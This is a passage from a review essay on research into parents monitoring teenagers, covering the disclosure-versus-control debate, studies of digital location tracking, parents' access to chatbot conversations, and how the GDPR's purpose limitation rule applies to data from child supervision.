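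Soenens and colleagues saw a gap in this reply, because Fletcher and colleagues had not measured disclosure. They surveyed 690 Belgian students aged 15 to 21, 566 of their mothers and 519 of their fathers, and got reports of substance use and delinquency from the students' friends. They compared three accounts: parenting might work only by encouraging disclosure, it might also add to parents' knowledge in other ways, or it might reduce problem behaviour directly as well.

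The middle account fitted best. Students disclosed more when their parents were warm, set clear expectations and kept track of them, and avoided psychological control, which means using guilt, shame or the withdrawal of love to manage a child. Parenting also added to parents' knowledge independently of disclosure, but it had no direct link with problem behaviour. On this view, parents matter a great deal, mostly because they affect whether their children talk to them. But parents may also find it easier to be warm to a teenager who talks, and Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) noted that without longitudinal data nobody could infer whether the parenting or the disclosure came first.

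Studies that follow families over time give more mixed results. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe Dutch research on adolescents from age 13 to 16 in which parents relaxed their control as delinquency rose and their children told them less. Some of the link between low control and trouble may therefore come from parents who have given up. In a Swedish study by Kakihara and colleagues, rules predicted a later fall in norm-breaking but also a fall in self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring made adolescents feel overcontrolled, and those who felt that way went on to break more rules and report more symptoms of depression.

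Findings on friendships are also mixed. In a Swedish study, Tilton-Weaver and colleagues found that parents' questions did not keep adolescents away from delinquent friends or reduce those friends' influence. Older adolescents with more monitoring rules chose friends who were less delinquent, but younger ones with more rules chose friends who were more delinquent.

### Where the dispute stands

The largest recent review, Pinquart and Reeg's *Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents* (2025), supports parts of both positions. It combined 571 studies with about two million participants and reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that more monitoring went with less use of alcohol, tobacco or drugs. Some studies measured monitoring and substance use at the same time. Others let Pinquart and Reeg test whether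 monitoring predicted a later change in substance use, which is closer to what a parent wants to know.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with substance use at the same time | Correlation with later change in substance use |
|---|---|---|
| Child disclosure | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Parental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Behavioural control | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Parental solicitation | −0.12 | −0.02 (could be zero) |

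Stattin and Kerr were right that disclosure has the strongest link at any one time. But its advantage over control almost disappears in the studies that followed adolescents over time, so Fletcher and colleagues were right that control deserves more credit. Solicitation has the weakest link in both cases. This matters for AI supervision because Pinquart and Reeg count checking records, such as social media posts, as solicitation, and monitoring software is closer to that than to rules or voluntary disclosure.

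All of these effects are small. If half of all teenagers had controlling parents and half of all teenagers drank, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that 46% of those with controlling parents drank, against 54% of the others. That difference is worth having across a whole country, but a family can predict very little from it about their own child.

Even these modest figures may not measure parents' effect on their children. Substance use also predicted a later fall in parental control (−0.12), so children influence their parents at least as much as their parents influence them. None of the 571 studies checked adolescents' reports of their own substance use against a drug test or a second informant. In *Parental monitoring and adolescent problem behaviors* (2016), Keijsers had already questioned whether research in this field could support causal conclusions, and Pinquart and Reeg call for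 randomised trials.

#### Monitoring that works without knowledge

A newer objection is that both sides have focused too much on what parents know. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that most of this knowledge comes from what children tell their parents, but argue that monitoring can change behaviour even when parents learn nothing from it. They imagine a parent who switches on location sharing and never opens the app. The teenager may still avoid certain places because her parent could look. Monitoring might also remind her of her parents' standards, or show her that they care.

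This is plausible, and it would give parents a reason to monitor even when they learn little from it. But the evidence is weaker than Aks and colleagues suggest. They found only three studies that tested the point, and report that what parents knew explained just 6% to 34% of the effect of monitoring. Those percentages come from two of the studies, because they could not be calculated from the published results of the third, by Fletcher and colleagues. In that third study, teenagers who were monitored more used more substances than teenagers who were monitored less but whose parents knew just as much. The 6% also looks like a mistake, because Aks and colleagues' own formula gives about 39% for the coefficients printed beside it.

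If monitoring works by deterrence, secret monitoring would not have this benefit, because a teenager can be deterred only by supervision she knows about. Deterrence also doesn't require anyone to keep a year of her movements on file. Researchers have begun to study directly whether real tracking apps deter anything.

The dispute is therefore narrower than it was in 2000. Both sides accept that parents learn most from what their children choose to tell them, and there is fair evidence that limits help a little. Parental questioning has the weakest support. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, an overview of a large research project, reports that parental control helps prevent criminal behaviour, while questioning has no similar benefit and can make matters worse for some adolescents.

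### How monitoring changes during adolescence

Most parents monitor their children less as the children grow up. Lionetti and colleagues measured this change by combining 31 longitudinal studies of adolescents aged 11 to 20. The studies were published between 2000 and 2015, and all used scales derived from Stattin and Kerr's.

They expressed each change as Cohen's *d*, which allows results from questionnaires with different scales to be combined. According to a footnote in the draft manuscript of *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, *d* here is the average change between the first and last survey, divided by the standard deviation of the changes (how much they varied between families). Parental control had a *d* of −0.395, a fall that researchers would usually call small to medium. If the changes followed a bell curve, control would have fallen in about 65% of families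 and risen in the rest. The last column of the table gives the same rough conversion for each measure.

| Measure | Studies | Participants | *d* | Families that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental control fell | 17 | 12,897 | −0.395 | About 65% |
| Parental knowledge fell | 9 | 5,510 | −0.245 | About 60% |
| Adolescent disclosure fell | 15 | 9,707 | −0.147 | About 56% |
| Adolescent secrecy rose | 6 | 4,368 | 0.194 | About 58% |

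The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. Two of the studies of control found unusually large falls, and without them the figure shrinks from −0.395 to −0.249. Studies that ran for more than two years found a much bigger fall in control (−0.581) than shorter ones (−0.139), so *d* is not a yearly rate. Families also varied a great deal, and a 15-year-old who tells her parents more than she did at 13 is not unusual.

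Parents and adolescents agreed that control had fallen, but they disagreed about whether parents asked fewer questions. Parents reported asking fewer as their children got older (−0.242), while adolescents reported no change (0.038). Lionetti and colleagues suggest that a question may feel more intrusive to an older teenager because she considers fewer parts of her life to be her parents' business. If so, she can feel more closely supervised even when the supervision hasn't changed.

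#### Why the average is not a target

The average decline in monitoring shows what families do, which may not be what is best for them. Teenagers also tend to sleep less as they get older, but that doesn't mean less sleep is good for them. To find the best level of monitoring, researchers would have to compare how adolescents fare when their parents relax it at different ages.

Some parents may relax too early. Pinquart and Reeg found that the link between monitoring and lower substance use was strongest at around 15, when many parents have already loosened their control. But the peak has other possible explanations. Few younger children use drugs or alcohol whatever their parents do, and older ones can often buy alcohol legally. Lionetti and colleagues add that parents are often badly informed about their children's mental health problems, and that the delay between first symptoms and treatment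 is worrying. A normal fall in parental knowledge may be part of the reason.

Keeping some things from one's parents is part of becoming independent, and ordinary teenagers do it more, on average, as they get older, so it would be wrong to treat the increase as a warning sign. A parent who installs monitoring software the first time a child closes the bedroom door may be treating normal development as a danger.

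The most useful thing about this decline for AI supervision may be that it often happens without parents deciding on it. They ask fewer questions each year as they adjust to their child. Location sharing does not adjust in this way, so families that hand monitoring to software have to make the change deliberately.

### What teenagers accept as their parents' business

The psychologist Judith Smetana and her colleagues found that teenagers most readily accept their parents' authority over moral matters, such as hurting or stealing from someone, and prudential matters, meaning their own health and safety. They are much less willing to accept it over personal matters, such as clothes, private conversations and how they spend their free time.

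These beliefs affect what parents find out. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that adolescents managed what their parents knew partly based on whether they thought their parents had a right to the information and whether they felt obliged to tell them. Monitoring matters that adolescents considered personal could lead them to resist it and try to get around it. Parents and teenagers in the American studies often disagreed about which matters were personal. Smetana and Rote (2014) found that a teenager's age helped explain how much the mother wanted to know, but not in the same way for every part of the teenager's life.

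In an experiment, Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver gave American adolescents short stories about parents who used moderate or high control over either safety or personal matters, and asked what the parents' behaviour meant. The adolescents took high control as a sign that the parents were intrusive and that the child mattered less to them. They reacted worst to high control over personal matters. Parents who intend their monitoring as care may therefore send the opposite message, although the study measured reactions to invented parents rather than the adolescents' own.

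A single AI system can cross these boundaries without anyone intending it to. Nell's phone can show that she got home at midnight, which concerns her safety. The same data can show that she spent the afternoon at a particular boy's house, which she would probably consider personal. Similarly, in chatbot supervision, a self-harm alert concerns safety, while Meta's weekly list of topics mostly covers ordinary conversation.

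Whether teenagers accept supervision doesn't settle whether it is justified, because they can be wrong about which matters are merely personal. A 14-year-old may regard messages from a man of 30 as a private relationship, while her parents rightly see a danger. Smetana's findings are more useful for predicting how a teenager will respond. If parents supervise something she considers private, they should expect her to try harder to hide it, so they need a better reason to supervise it.

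### Privacy invasion and later secrecy

Supervision can also leave parents knowing less. Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents and both of their parents for three years, starting when the adolescents were about 13 (*I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, 2013). When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' increased secrecy helped explain the drop.

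This fits what Stattin and Kerr found about disclosure. If most of what parents know comes from what a teenager tells them, monitoring her adds to their knowledge only if it reveals more than it stops her from telling them. Even if they end up with more facts, they may be worse off, because an app can report that she is at a friend's house but not that she is unhappy there and wants to be picked up.

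Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because worried parents are more likely to pry. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that some deliberately invade their children's privacy to get the information the children are withholding, so secrecy can lead to snooping as well as result from it. Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues point out in *Mind your own business!* that feeling invaded probably provokes arguments, but frequent arguments may also make adolescents quicker to feel invaded.

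Comparisons between families can also mislead. In *Adolescent perceptions of parental privacy invasion and adolescent secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues describe the link between parents' prying and teenagers' secrecy as an illustration of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole population disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. Teenagers whose parents pry more might be more secretive than other teenagers, even if more prying by their own parents did not make them more secretive. Hawk's finding is a good reason for parents to be careful, but they cannot use it to predict how their own teenager will react.

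More recent work supports a weaker version of the same idea. In Selçuk and colleagues' eight-country study, adolescents whose parents had used psychological control when they were 13 were more likely to feel overcontrolled at 15, and those who felt overcontrolled disclosed less at 16. However, the indirect association between psychological control and lower disclosure was very small (−0.010). Ordinary questions and rules showed no such association. How parents treat their children may matter more than whether they monitor them.

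### Cultural limits

Much of this evidence comes from Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States. Only one of the studies that Lionetti and colleagues combined included a non-Western sample, of Chinese adolescents. Expectations about obedience and family privacy differ between countries, so the same rule could seem caring in one place and insulting in another.

Earlier research partly supports this. Selçuk and colleagues describe a study in Turkey in which adolescents considered their parents' questions and rules highly legitimate and did not find them intrusive. In China, rules were not linked to feeling invaded, but questions were modestly linked to it. In Sweden and the Netherlands, adolescents whose parents asked more questions or set more rules often felt more invaded or overcontrolled.

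Selçuk and colleagues tested the idea directly, however, by comparing Italy, Sweden and the United States, which score as more individualistic, with Colombia, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand, which score as more collectivistic. They found no reliable difference between the two groups in how parenting related to disclosure. The study could have missed differences between particular countries, because it grouped Jordan with Thailand and most countries contributed little more than 100 adolescents each.

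Privacy matters outside the West too. Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, note that Chinese tradition treats privacy as something the family shares under the parents' authority, but that Chinese adolescents today strongly want privacy of their own. A company that sells the same monitoring app in Stockholm and Shanghai can expect some teenagers in both cities to resent it.

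### Teenagers at higher risk

Closer supervision may help more when a teenager has more opportunity to get into trouble. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a study of young American adolescents by Laird and colleagues, in which mothers' questions were associated with a fall in delinquency among those who spent a lot of time unsupervised and among those who doubted their parents' right to ask. Parents may learn least by waiting when their children feel no obligation to tell them anything, which could explain the second result, though it may seem surprising after Smetana's findings.

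In the Swedish Millennium Cohort, by contrast, parental questioning was most likely to worsen outcomes for adolescents with adventurous temperaments or poor relationships with their parents, two groups that many people would want to watch more closely. The two results come from different countries and may concern different ages, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But they make it unsafe to assume that a teenager who takes more risks will benefit from more questions.

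Illness is a clearer case, because parents may need particular information to keep a child alive. Lionetti and colleagues excluded adolescents with conditions such as diabetes, so parents can't use the average decline in that study to decide when a 15-year-old can manage her own insulin. Severe drug problems are harder to judge. Only 13 of the studies Pinquart and Reeg collected covered substance use disorders, and only 7 covered hard drugs. If Nell became addicted at 16, her parents might well be right to supervise her more closely, but they would have to rely on what they and her doctors knew about her, because research on ordinary teenagers would be little help.

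## What studies of digital tracking of teenagers have found

When Nell's mother asks where she is going, Nell can tell her, lie, or refuse to answer. If the family shares locations, her mother can see where she is without asking. The findings about questions and house rules may therefore not apply to a system that reports a teenager's position all day. Researchers have begun to study tracking itself, but they know much more about how common it is than about its effects.

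### How tracking differs from asking

*Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) compares tracking with conversation. Parents who ask their child usually hear about one outing, and the account is sometimes late or false, but they also learn how the child feels about it. Parents who track get precise information at any moment and a history they can scroll through, but they don't learn the child's feelings or reasons. For example, a school portal can show a bad grade without explaining it. Tracking also takes very little effort and works no matter how badly parent and child are getting on.

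The main reason to doubt that the older findings apply to digital tracking is that tracking lets parents know things their children haven't told them. Stattin and Kerr linked lower delinquency to what teenagers chose to tell their parents, but a mother who tracks her son can know where he has been all week without talking to him. The findings on rules don't transfer easily either, because an app can show whether a teenager kept her curfew but doesn't set one.

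Tracking is also continuous. Parents tire of asking questions and teenagers tire of answering them, which limits how much parents ask, but a phone keeps sending its location even when no one wants to know it.

Parents can also track in secret, because some apps and portals don't require the child's consent. Most teenagers whose parents track them seem to know, though. In April 2025 Boele and colleagues asked 271 Dutch teenagers how often they thought their parents tracked them, and about half gave the same answer as their parents. The rest guessed too high more often than too low. Depending on what the parents tracked, only 4% to 7% of the teenagers wrongly believed that they weren't being tracked at all. But both parent and child had volunteered for the study, and parents who track in secret have good reason not to volunteer.

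### How many parents track

*Digital location tracking* (Burnell, Andrade and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the subject, covered 729 adolescents with an average age of 15. About half of the parents and adolescents reported location tracking. Davis, Thornburg and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Digital Location Tracking of Children and Adolescents* and found that estimates of the share of US families using location tracking ranged from 33% to 69%. They criticised the field for relying on convenience samples, which are made up of families who were easy to recruit.

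*Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers*, a larger and more recent study, found a higher figure. It used data on 2,736 families with teenagers aged 14 to 17 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows American children as they grow up. The results were weighted to match the US population. Between July 2023 and February 2024, 76% of parents had location tracking switched on, and 34% checked it daily. Some of the increase over earlier estimates may come from the wording of the question, because a parent can have tracking switched on but rarely check it.

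For their Dutch study, Boele and colleagues surveyed 525 pairs of a parent and an adolescent aged 11 to 18 in October 2024. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They asked how often the parent checked the child's location, school information such as grades and attendance, and bank account. All but two of the parents tracked at least one of these. *Tracking Teens* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2025), a report for the Dutch public, gives the share of teenagers who found each kind of tracking unacceptable.

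| What parents track | Parents who track it | Most common frequency among those who do | Teenagers who say it is not okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| School performance | 96.4% | Several times a week | 5% |
| Bank account | 90.1% | Several times a month | 6% |
| Location | 65.7% | Several times a week | 26% |

These tools need little or no AI, so the studies are only indirect evidence about AI supervision of teenagers at home, though they are the nearest available. They also show that parents track in different ways. Only 7.8% of the Dutch parents tracked all three things equally often, and the three habits were only weakly related.

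Location tracking may not decline with age the way parental control does. Parents of older Dutch adolescents checked their children's grades less often than parents of younger ones did, but checked their location slightly more often. Boele and colleagues suggest that parents worry first about school and later, when their children spend more time out of the house, about where they go. But in Burnell and colleagues' sample, parents were more likely to track younger adolescents. The two teams asked different questions, and parents could easily be less likely to start tracking a 17-year-old but look more often once they had the app.

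### What teenagers accept

Most of the Dutch teenagers accepted tracking, including location tracking. But when Boele and colleagues asked 335 of them in April 2025 how often it was acceptable, only about 10% chose daily. If American teenagers feel the same way, many of the 34% of American parents who check every day do so more often than their children would like.

Boele and colleagues compared their 2024 sample with 175 pairs surveyed in 2019, and found that parents in 2024 tracked location more often and that adolescents minded it less. The comparison is rough because the earlier sample was small and came from different families. Teenagers may accept tracking partly because all their friends are tracked, so their acceptance is weak evidence that tracking is harmless, but it does suggest that most of them are not outraged by it.

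A Belgian study gives a better idea of what they are accepting. Between January and March 2025 Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues (2026), in *Intimate surveillance of the ordinary*, held 21 focus groups with 147 young people aged 13 to 16, about two-thirds of them girls. Most shared their location with parents, friends or both, and called it no big deal. But they expected the people watching to follow three unwritten rules:

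- Only close and trusted people should have access.
- Nobody should watch continuously. Parents should look when something is unusual, for instance when a child is late and not answering the phone.
- The app should confirm what people already expect, such as the usual route home from school. Parents shouldn't use it to find out new things or to check that a child has kept a promise.

The last rule is relevant to disclosure, because these teenagers usually told their parents where they were going and the app confirmed what they had said. Used this way, tracking supplements disclosure. A parent who stops asking because the app already has the answer is using it differently, and a survey that only counts how often parents look does not distinguish between these uses.

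The young people easily enforced the rules on each other. They half-jokingly called friends who looked too often "stalkers", and cut off those who kept doing it. One 15-year-old paused her location because her best friend checked it as often as every 20 minutes. Parents were harder to refuse. A 15-year-old boy said he would argue if his mother wanted his location while he was a student, but would find it hard to say no if she insisted. Teenagers who felt unable to switch tracking off sometimes evaded it by leaving the phone at a friend's house, blaming a technical fault, or carrying a second phone.

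Some teenagers leave their phone somewhere their parents approve of and then go where they shouldn't, which weakens Aks and colleagues' argument that tracking deters them. Tracking may deter some teenagers, but the parents of those who use such tricks have false information, which they trust more than they would trust an excuse. The focus groups can't show how common this is, because they took place in classrooms, where some pupils may have exaggerated and others may have kept quiet.

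The participants also doubted that tracking would help in a real emergency. They pointed out that nobody is watching most of the time, that a dot that has stopped moving doesn't mean someone is in trouble, and that a kidnapper would hardly let them keep their phone. Yet many, especially girls, felt safer being tracked, and some had asked their parents to do it. Dereymaeker and colleagues see a conflict between this feeling of safety and how rarely parents check the tracking, which gives them little chance to intervene. The conflict is only partial, since a parent who looks only when a child is two hours late could still find her. Continuous watching would add protection mainly in emergencies that nobody has noticed yet, where the teenagers thought tracking least useful.

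### Whether tracked teenagers fare better or worse

The studies do not agree. Burnell and colleagues found more behaviour problems and more drinking among tracked adolescents, but the links were not consistent across parents' and adolescents' reports. Tracking seemed to be linked with behaviour problems and cannabis use mainly among older adolescents and those who described their parents less positively, but these results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. If real, the pattern would fit the idea that tracking does more harm when a teenager is nearly grown up or feels controlled.

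*Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers* found that parents who checked about once a week had higher incomes and more education, were warmer towards their children and had less conflict with them than parents who rarely or never tracked, or who checked daily or more. Teenagers whose parents checked several times a day had markedly more behaviour problems. Families whose parents tracked openly got on better than those whose parents tracked covertly.

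Families with more money and less conflict probably have calmer teenagers for many reasons, and parents of calm teenagers have little cause to check more often. This finding is therefore not grounds for recommending one check a week.

In the Dutch study, by contrast, teenagers who were tracked more often were no more anxious, depressed or frustrated in their need for autonomy. Frequent tracking was weakly associated with overprotective parenting (standardised coefficients between 0.13 and 0.19). For location tracking, this association appeared only when parents described their own overprotectiveness, not when their children described it.

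This null result makes large harms less likely, but small ones could have gone undetected. A study of 525 pairs would miss a true correlation of 0.08 slightly more than half the time, and effects of about that size are typical in research on parental monitoring. Boele and colleagues also didn't measure delinquency or drug use, the outcomes for which the American studies found their warning signs.

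An average can also hide different effects in different families. *The association between parenting styles and location tracking among adolescents* (2026), a survey of 635 Israelis aged 12 to 18, linked tracking both to close relationships between parents and children and to overparenting. Close relationships were more common when parents combined warmth with firm rules, and overparenting was more common when parents were authoritarian or permissive. If tracking is harmless in the close families and harmful in the overparenting ones, a study that mixes them will find a weak effect or none.

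Cox (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Parental Use of Digital Location Tracking Technology*, an undergraduate thesis reviewing studies of how tracking affects young people. Cox searched a psychology database and found only five studies that qualified. They linked tracking to more substance use, lower self-esteem and more conflict with parents, but also to parents who were more involved and more connected with their children. Five studies are too few to justify much confidence in these findings.

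The evidence for limits on devices is somewhat stronger than the evidence for tracking. *Longitudinal Patterns of Digital Parenting Restrictions and Adolescent Screen Use*, another analysis of ABCD data, followed 8,096 adolescents over three rounds of surveys and recorded some of their phone use automatically. Those under the tightest restrictions reported 56 fewer minutes of screen time a day than those under the loosest, though the gap narrowed as they got older. The restrictions are meant to reduce screen time, but less screen time doesn't necessarily mean better health or behaviour.

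### Why these studies cannot show cause

Almost all the evidence on location tracking is cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured the tracking and the teenagers' problems at about the same time. The ABCD Study follows children for years, but the tracking analysis used assessments from a single eight-month period. If tracked teenagers are in more trouble, the tracking may have made the trouble worse, or their parents may have started tracking them because of it. A third factor, such as constant arguments at home, could also cause both.

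The second possibility can make a helpful tool look harmful. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 200 are in serious difficulty. Parents track 120 of those 200 because they are worried, and 160 of the other 800. Suppose tracking gets 30 of the 120 out of difficulty and harms nobody. A researcher who surveys everyone afterwards will find 90 of the 280 tracked teenagers in difficulty, or 32%, against 80 of the 720 untracked ones, or 11%. The tracked teenagers are about three times as likely to be in difficulty, even though tracking helped.

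The same process can also lead a survey to find no association. If parents track teenagers who are struggling and the tracking helps, the two effects may cancel out.

Parents' fears and teenagers' circumstances probably each explain part of the tracking. Boele and colleagues found that parents who saw the world as dangerous or had trouble tolerating uncertainty tracked slightly more, but parents who were more anxious in general did not. Parents also tracked teenagers in less academic school programs more often, possibly because they thought these teenagers were more at risk.

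A study of ordinary parental monitoring shows why it helps to follow families over time. In *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use*, Alexander, Freis and colleagues (2023) followed 670 adolescent twins in the US for up to two years. The twins used an app to report their alcohol and cannabis use about once a week and, every two months, how much their parents knew about their lives. At the start, twins whose parents knew more tended to use less of both (correlations between −0.24 and −0.29). But twins whose parents came to know less over the two years did not reliably start using more. Alexander and colleagues concluded that monitoring and substance use may not be causally related in ordinary older teenagers.

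Because the study used twins, the researchers could check whether the same genes influenced both monitoring and substance use, which would link the two without either causing the other. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. The study's app also recorded the twins' locations for the researchers, not the parents. Twins whose cannabis use rose spent less time at home between midnight and 5 am. Location data can therefore contain a warning sign, but this finding doesn't show whether a parent who sees it can do anything useful about it.

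Boele and colleagues call for similar research on tracking that would compare each family with itself over time. If a teenager hides more in the months when her parents monitor her more, permanent differences between families can't be the reason, though temporary ones still can. A father may start checking his daughter's phone in the same week that she starts lying to him, and even monthly surveys might not show which came first.

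Only a randomised trial would settle the matter. Researchers could recruit families that already share locations and randomly assign them, for a school year, to carry on as before, leave sharing on but look only in an emergency, or switch it off. The second group would test whether tracking deters teenagers even when nobody looks. The researchers would measure how much the teenagers told their parents, how much trouble they got into and how anxious everyone was, and check app records to see who kept to the arrangement.

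Such a trial would need about 600 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the long-term link between parental control and substance use. It would be easier to defend ethically than one that imposed tracking on teenagers, since researchers would only ask some families to cut back on tracking they already do. It couldn't show whether tracking saves lives, because the emergencies that parents fear most are too rare. The most fearful parents would probably refuse to take part, so the results might not apply to them.

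### Tracking into adulthood

Many parents keep tracking their child's location after the child turns 18. In February 2026 the University of Michigan surveyed 1,542 US parents of 18- to 25-year-olds for Mott Poll's *Safety or Surveillance* (2026), and 52% said they tracked their child's location. Of those, 71% left tracking on all the time. The sample came from households where a child aged 13 to 25 lived, so it probably under-represents students who have moved out.

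In *Digital location tracking in the parent/caregiver-college student dyad*, Chase, Brown and colleagues (2024) surveyed 706 students at colleges and universities in the south-eastern US. Nearly half said that a parent was tracking them or had done so. Students whose parents still tracked them were more likely to describe those parents as hovering and as less supportive of their independence. Again, this may be because parents who are already controlling track more.

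Parents in the Mott Poll most often gave peace of mind (68%) and emergencies (64%) as their reasons for tracking, while 11% had no particular reason. Although 95% said that tracking helped them worry less, 23% said that it sometimes made them more anxious than reassured, so at least 18% said both. Boele and colleagues also raise the possibility that tracking may make parents of younger teenagers more fearful.

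Of the parents who tracked their son or daughter, 96% said that he or she knew about it, but only 54% said they had offered the choice of not being tracked. That share was 47% among parents of those aged 18 to 20 and 61% among parents of older ones. These are the parents' own accounts, and their children might remember fewer offers.

However, tracking at this age is often mutual. The poll's figures imply that about four in five tracking parents have a child who also tracks them, whereas the Belgian teenagers often could not see their parents' location. Mutual tracking between two adults is closer to an arrangement between equals, provided that either of them could end it.

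### Parents' access to chatbot conversations

Research on supervising teenagers' chatbot use is at an earlier stage. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined what parents want and know, but none of those described here measures what happens to teenagers when parents get alerts or read their conversations. These studies therefore don't show whether such access makes teenagers safer, more secretive or neither.

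For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed them 12 invented chatbot exchanges, including one in which a child asks about climbing onto the roof to see the stars. Most of the parents wanted an immediate alert when a child raised a sensitive topic, and controls that could vary with the child's age. Because the exchanges were invented, no real child could lose privacy or stop confiding in the chatbot, so the parents may have underestimated the harm alerts can do.

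Experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried about how young people would react to monitoring. One argued that they would not willingly use a companion chatbot that logged every conversation for their parents, because "they'd feel like they're just being monitored". Outside a crisis, the experts preferred to give a young person practical help or put them in touch with a professional. They supported alerts much more strongly for suicide risk, and one participant wanted to hear about any suicidal message.

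*What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts about AI companions in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. Emotional support was the benefit teenagers mentioned most prominently and the use parents were least likely to see. This could be an argument for giving parents access, since they can't judge the quality of support they don't know about. But a parent who reads the conversations will often be reading ones in which a teenager was looking for comfort.

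Teenagers' mostly calm response to location tracking is a poor guide to how they would respond to parents reading their chatbot conversations. Boele and colleagues note that teenagers might consider their phone use more private than their grades or spending, and a conversation with a chatbot can be more private still. The Belgian teenagers accepted tracking as long as their parents learned nothing new from it, but a parent who reads a chat log is usually looking for something new.

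## What purpose limitation law restrains and what it misses

European data protection law limits what companies and schools may do with the data that supervision produces. Its main rule against scope creep, purpose limitation, works well when a company finds a new use for a child's data, but it does much less when the supervision stays the same while the child grows up.

### The rule and its five factors

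The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets out purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b). An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a crib camera, that is usually the company that sells it.

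Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, describe the rule as a test in two steps. The controller first asks whether the new use has a different purpose from the original one. If it does, the controller then asks whether the new use is still compatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
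- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person concerned
- the nature of the data, with particular attention to sensitive kinds such as health data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The list is open-ended, and no factor has a fixed weight. The controller can skip this compatibility test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if a law protecting an important public interest authorises it. The GDPR also treats research, archiving in the public interest and statistics as compatible purposes if the controller applies suitable safeguards.

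Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* gives the example of a family doctor who passes a patient list to a spouse's travel agency so that it can offer holidays to patients who need to recuperate. The ICO considers this plainly incompatible with the original purpose. It says a new purpose is generally likely to be incompatible if it is very different from the original, would surprise people, or would affect them in an unjustified way.

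The ICO also presents the rule as a protection against function creep. Controllers have to tell people about a new purpose before they reuse the data. According to Koops, function creep happens without debate, and this notice should prompt one.

### The Digi judgment

In 2022 the EU Court of Justice applied both purpose limitation and storage limitation to a database that a company had forgotten. Halász describes the case (C-77/21) in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, had copied customers' details into a test database to correct errors. It finished the tests in April 2018 but never deleted the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker reported that a flaw in Digi's website exposed the copy. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €260,000, for breaching both principles.

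The Court of Justice held that purpose limitation allows a company to copy data for testing if the testing is compatible with the original purpose. It found a specific link between the two in this case, because errors in Digi's subscriber database could harm the service customers were paying for. The testing was also consistent with what those customers could legitimately expect. But Digi could not keep the copy once it had finished the tests and corrections, because storage limitation bars a controller from keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires.

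A Budapest court then overturned the finding that Digi had breached purpose limitation but upheld the finding on storage. The authority reduced the fine to 80 million forints, which covered the storage breach and Digi's poor security. Digi's new use of the data was therefore lawful, but the company broke the law by forgetting to delete the data when it was no longer needed for that use.

The Budapest court said that processing which begins lawfully can become unlawful once the data are no longer necessary. This could apply to the supervision of a child who has outgrown the reason for it. The court also suggested that meeting a single factor might make a new purpose compatible. That would make the test very weak, since a company could encrypt its files and claim to have met the factor on safeguards. The Court of Justice referred national courts to the criteria as a whole, which is the more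 sensible reading.

### Three new uses for a nursery video

Nell's parents put a camera over her crib so they would know if she stopped breathing. Suppose the camera company keeps the footage and later finds three more uses for it. First, its engineers want to know why the camera keeps sending false alarms. Then the company wants to train a sleep-analysis model to sell to other businesses. Finally, when Nell is 14, it offers her parents a wellbeing score that combines her sleep as a baby with data from her phone.

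| Factor | Fixing the fault | Training a model for sale | Scoring her wellbeing at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Close: the alarm has to work | Partial: same subject, different customers | Weak: a different question, 14 years later |
| Context | Parents expect a company to repair its product | Parents wanted help with their own baby | Nell was an infant and had no say |
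| Nature of the data | Video of a baby at home, perhaps health data | The same | The same, plus guesses about her mental health |
| Consequences | Small if the company deletes the copies | Strangers may see the footage, and a model may retain traces of it | Her parents may treat her differently |
| Safeguards | Few staff, few clips, quick deletion | Blurred faces, coded names, smaller samples | Little help, because the score has to be about her |
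| Likely result | Compatible | Doubtful | Incompatible |

Fixing the fault closely resembles what Digi did, and the same condition applies. The engineers may copy footage from the nights with false alarms, but they should not take the whole archive, and they have to delete the clips when they finish.

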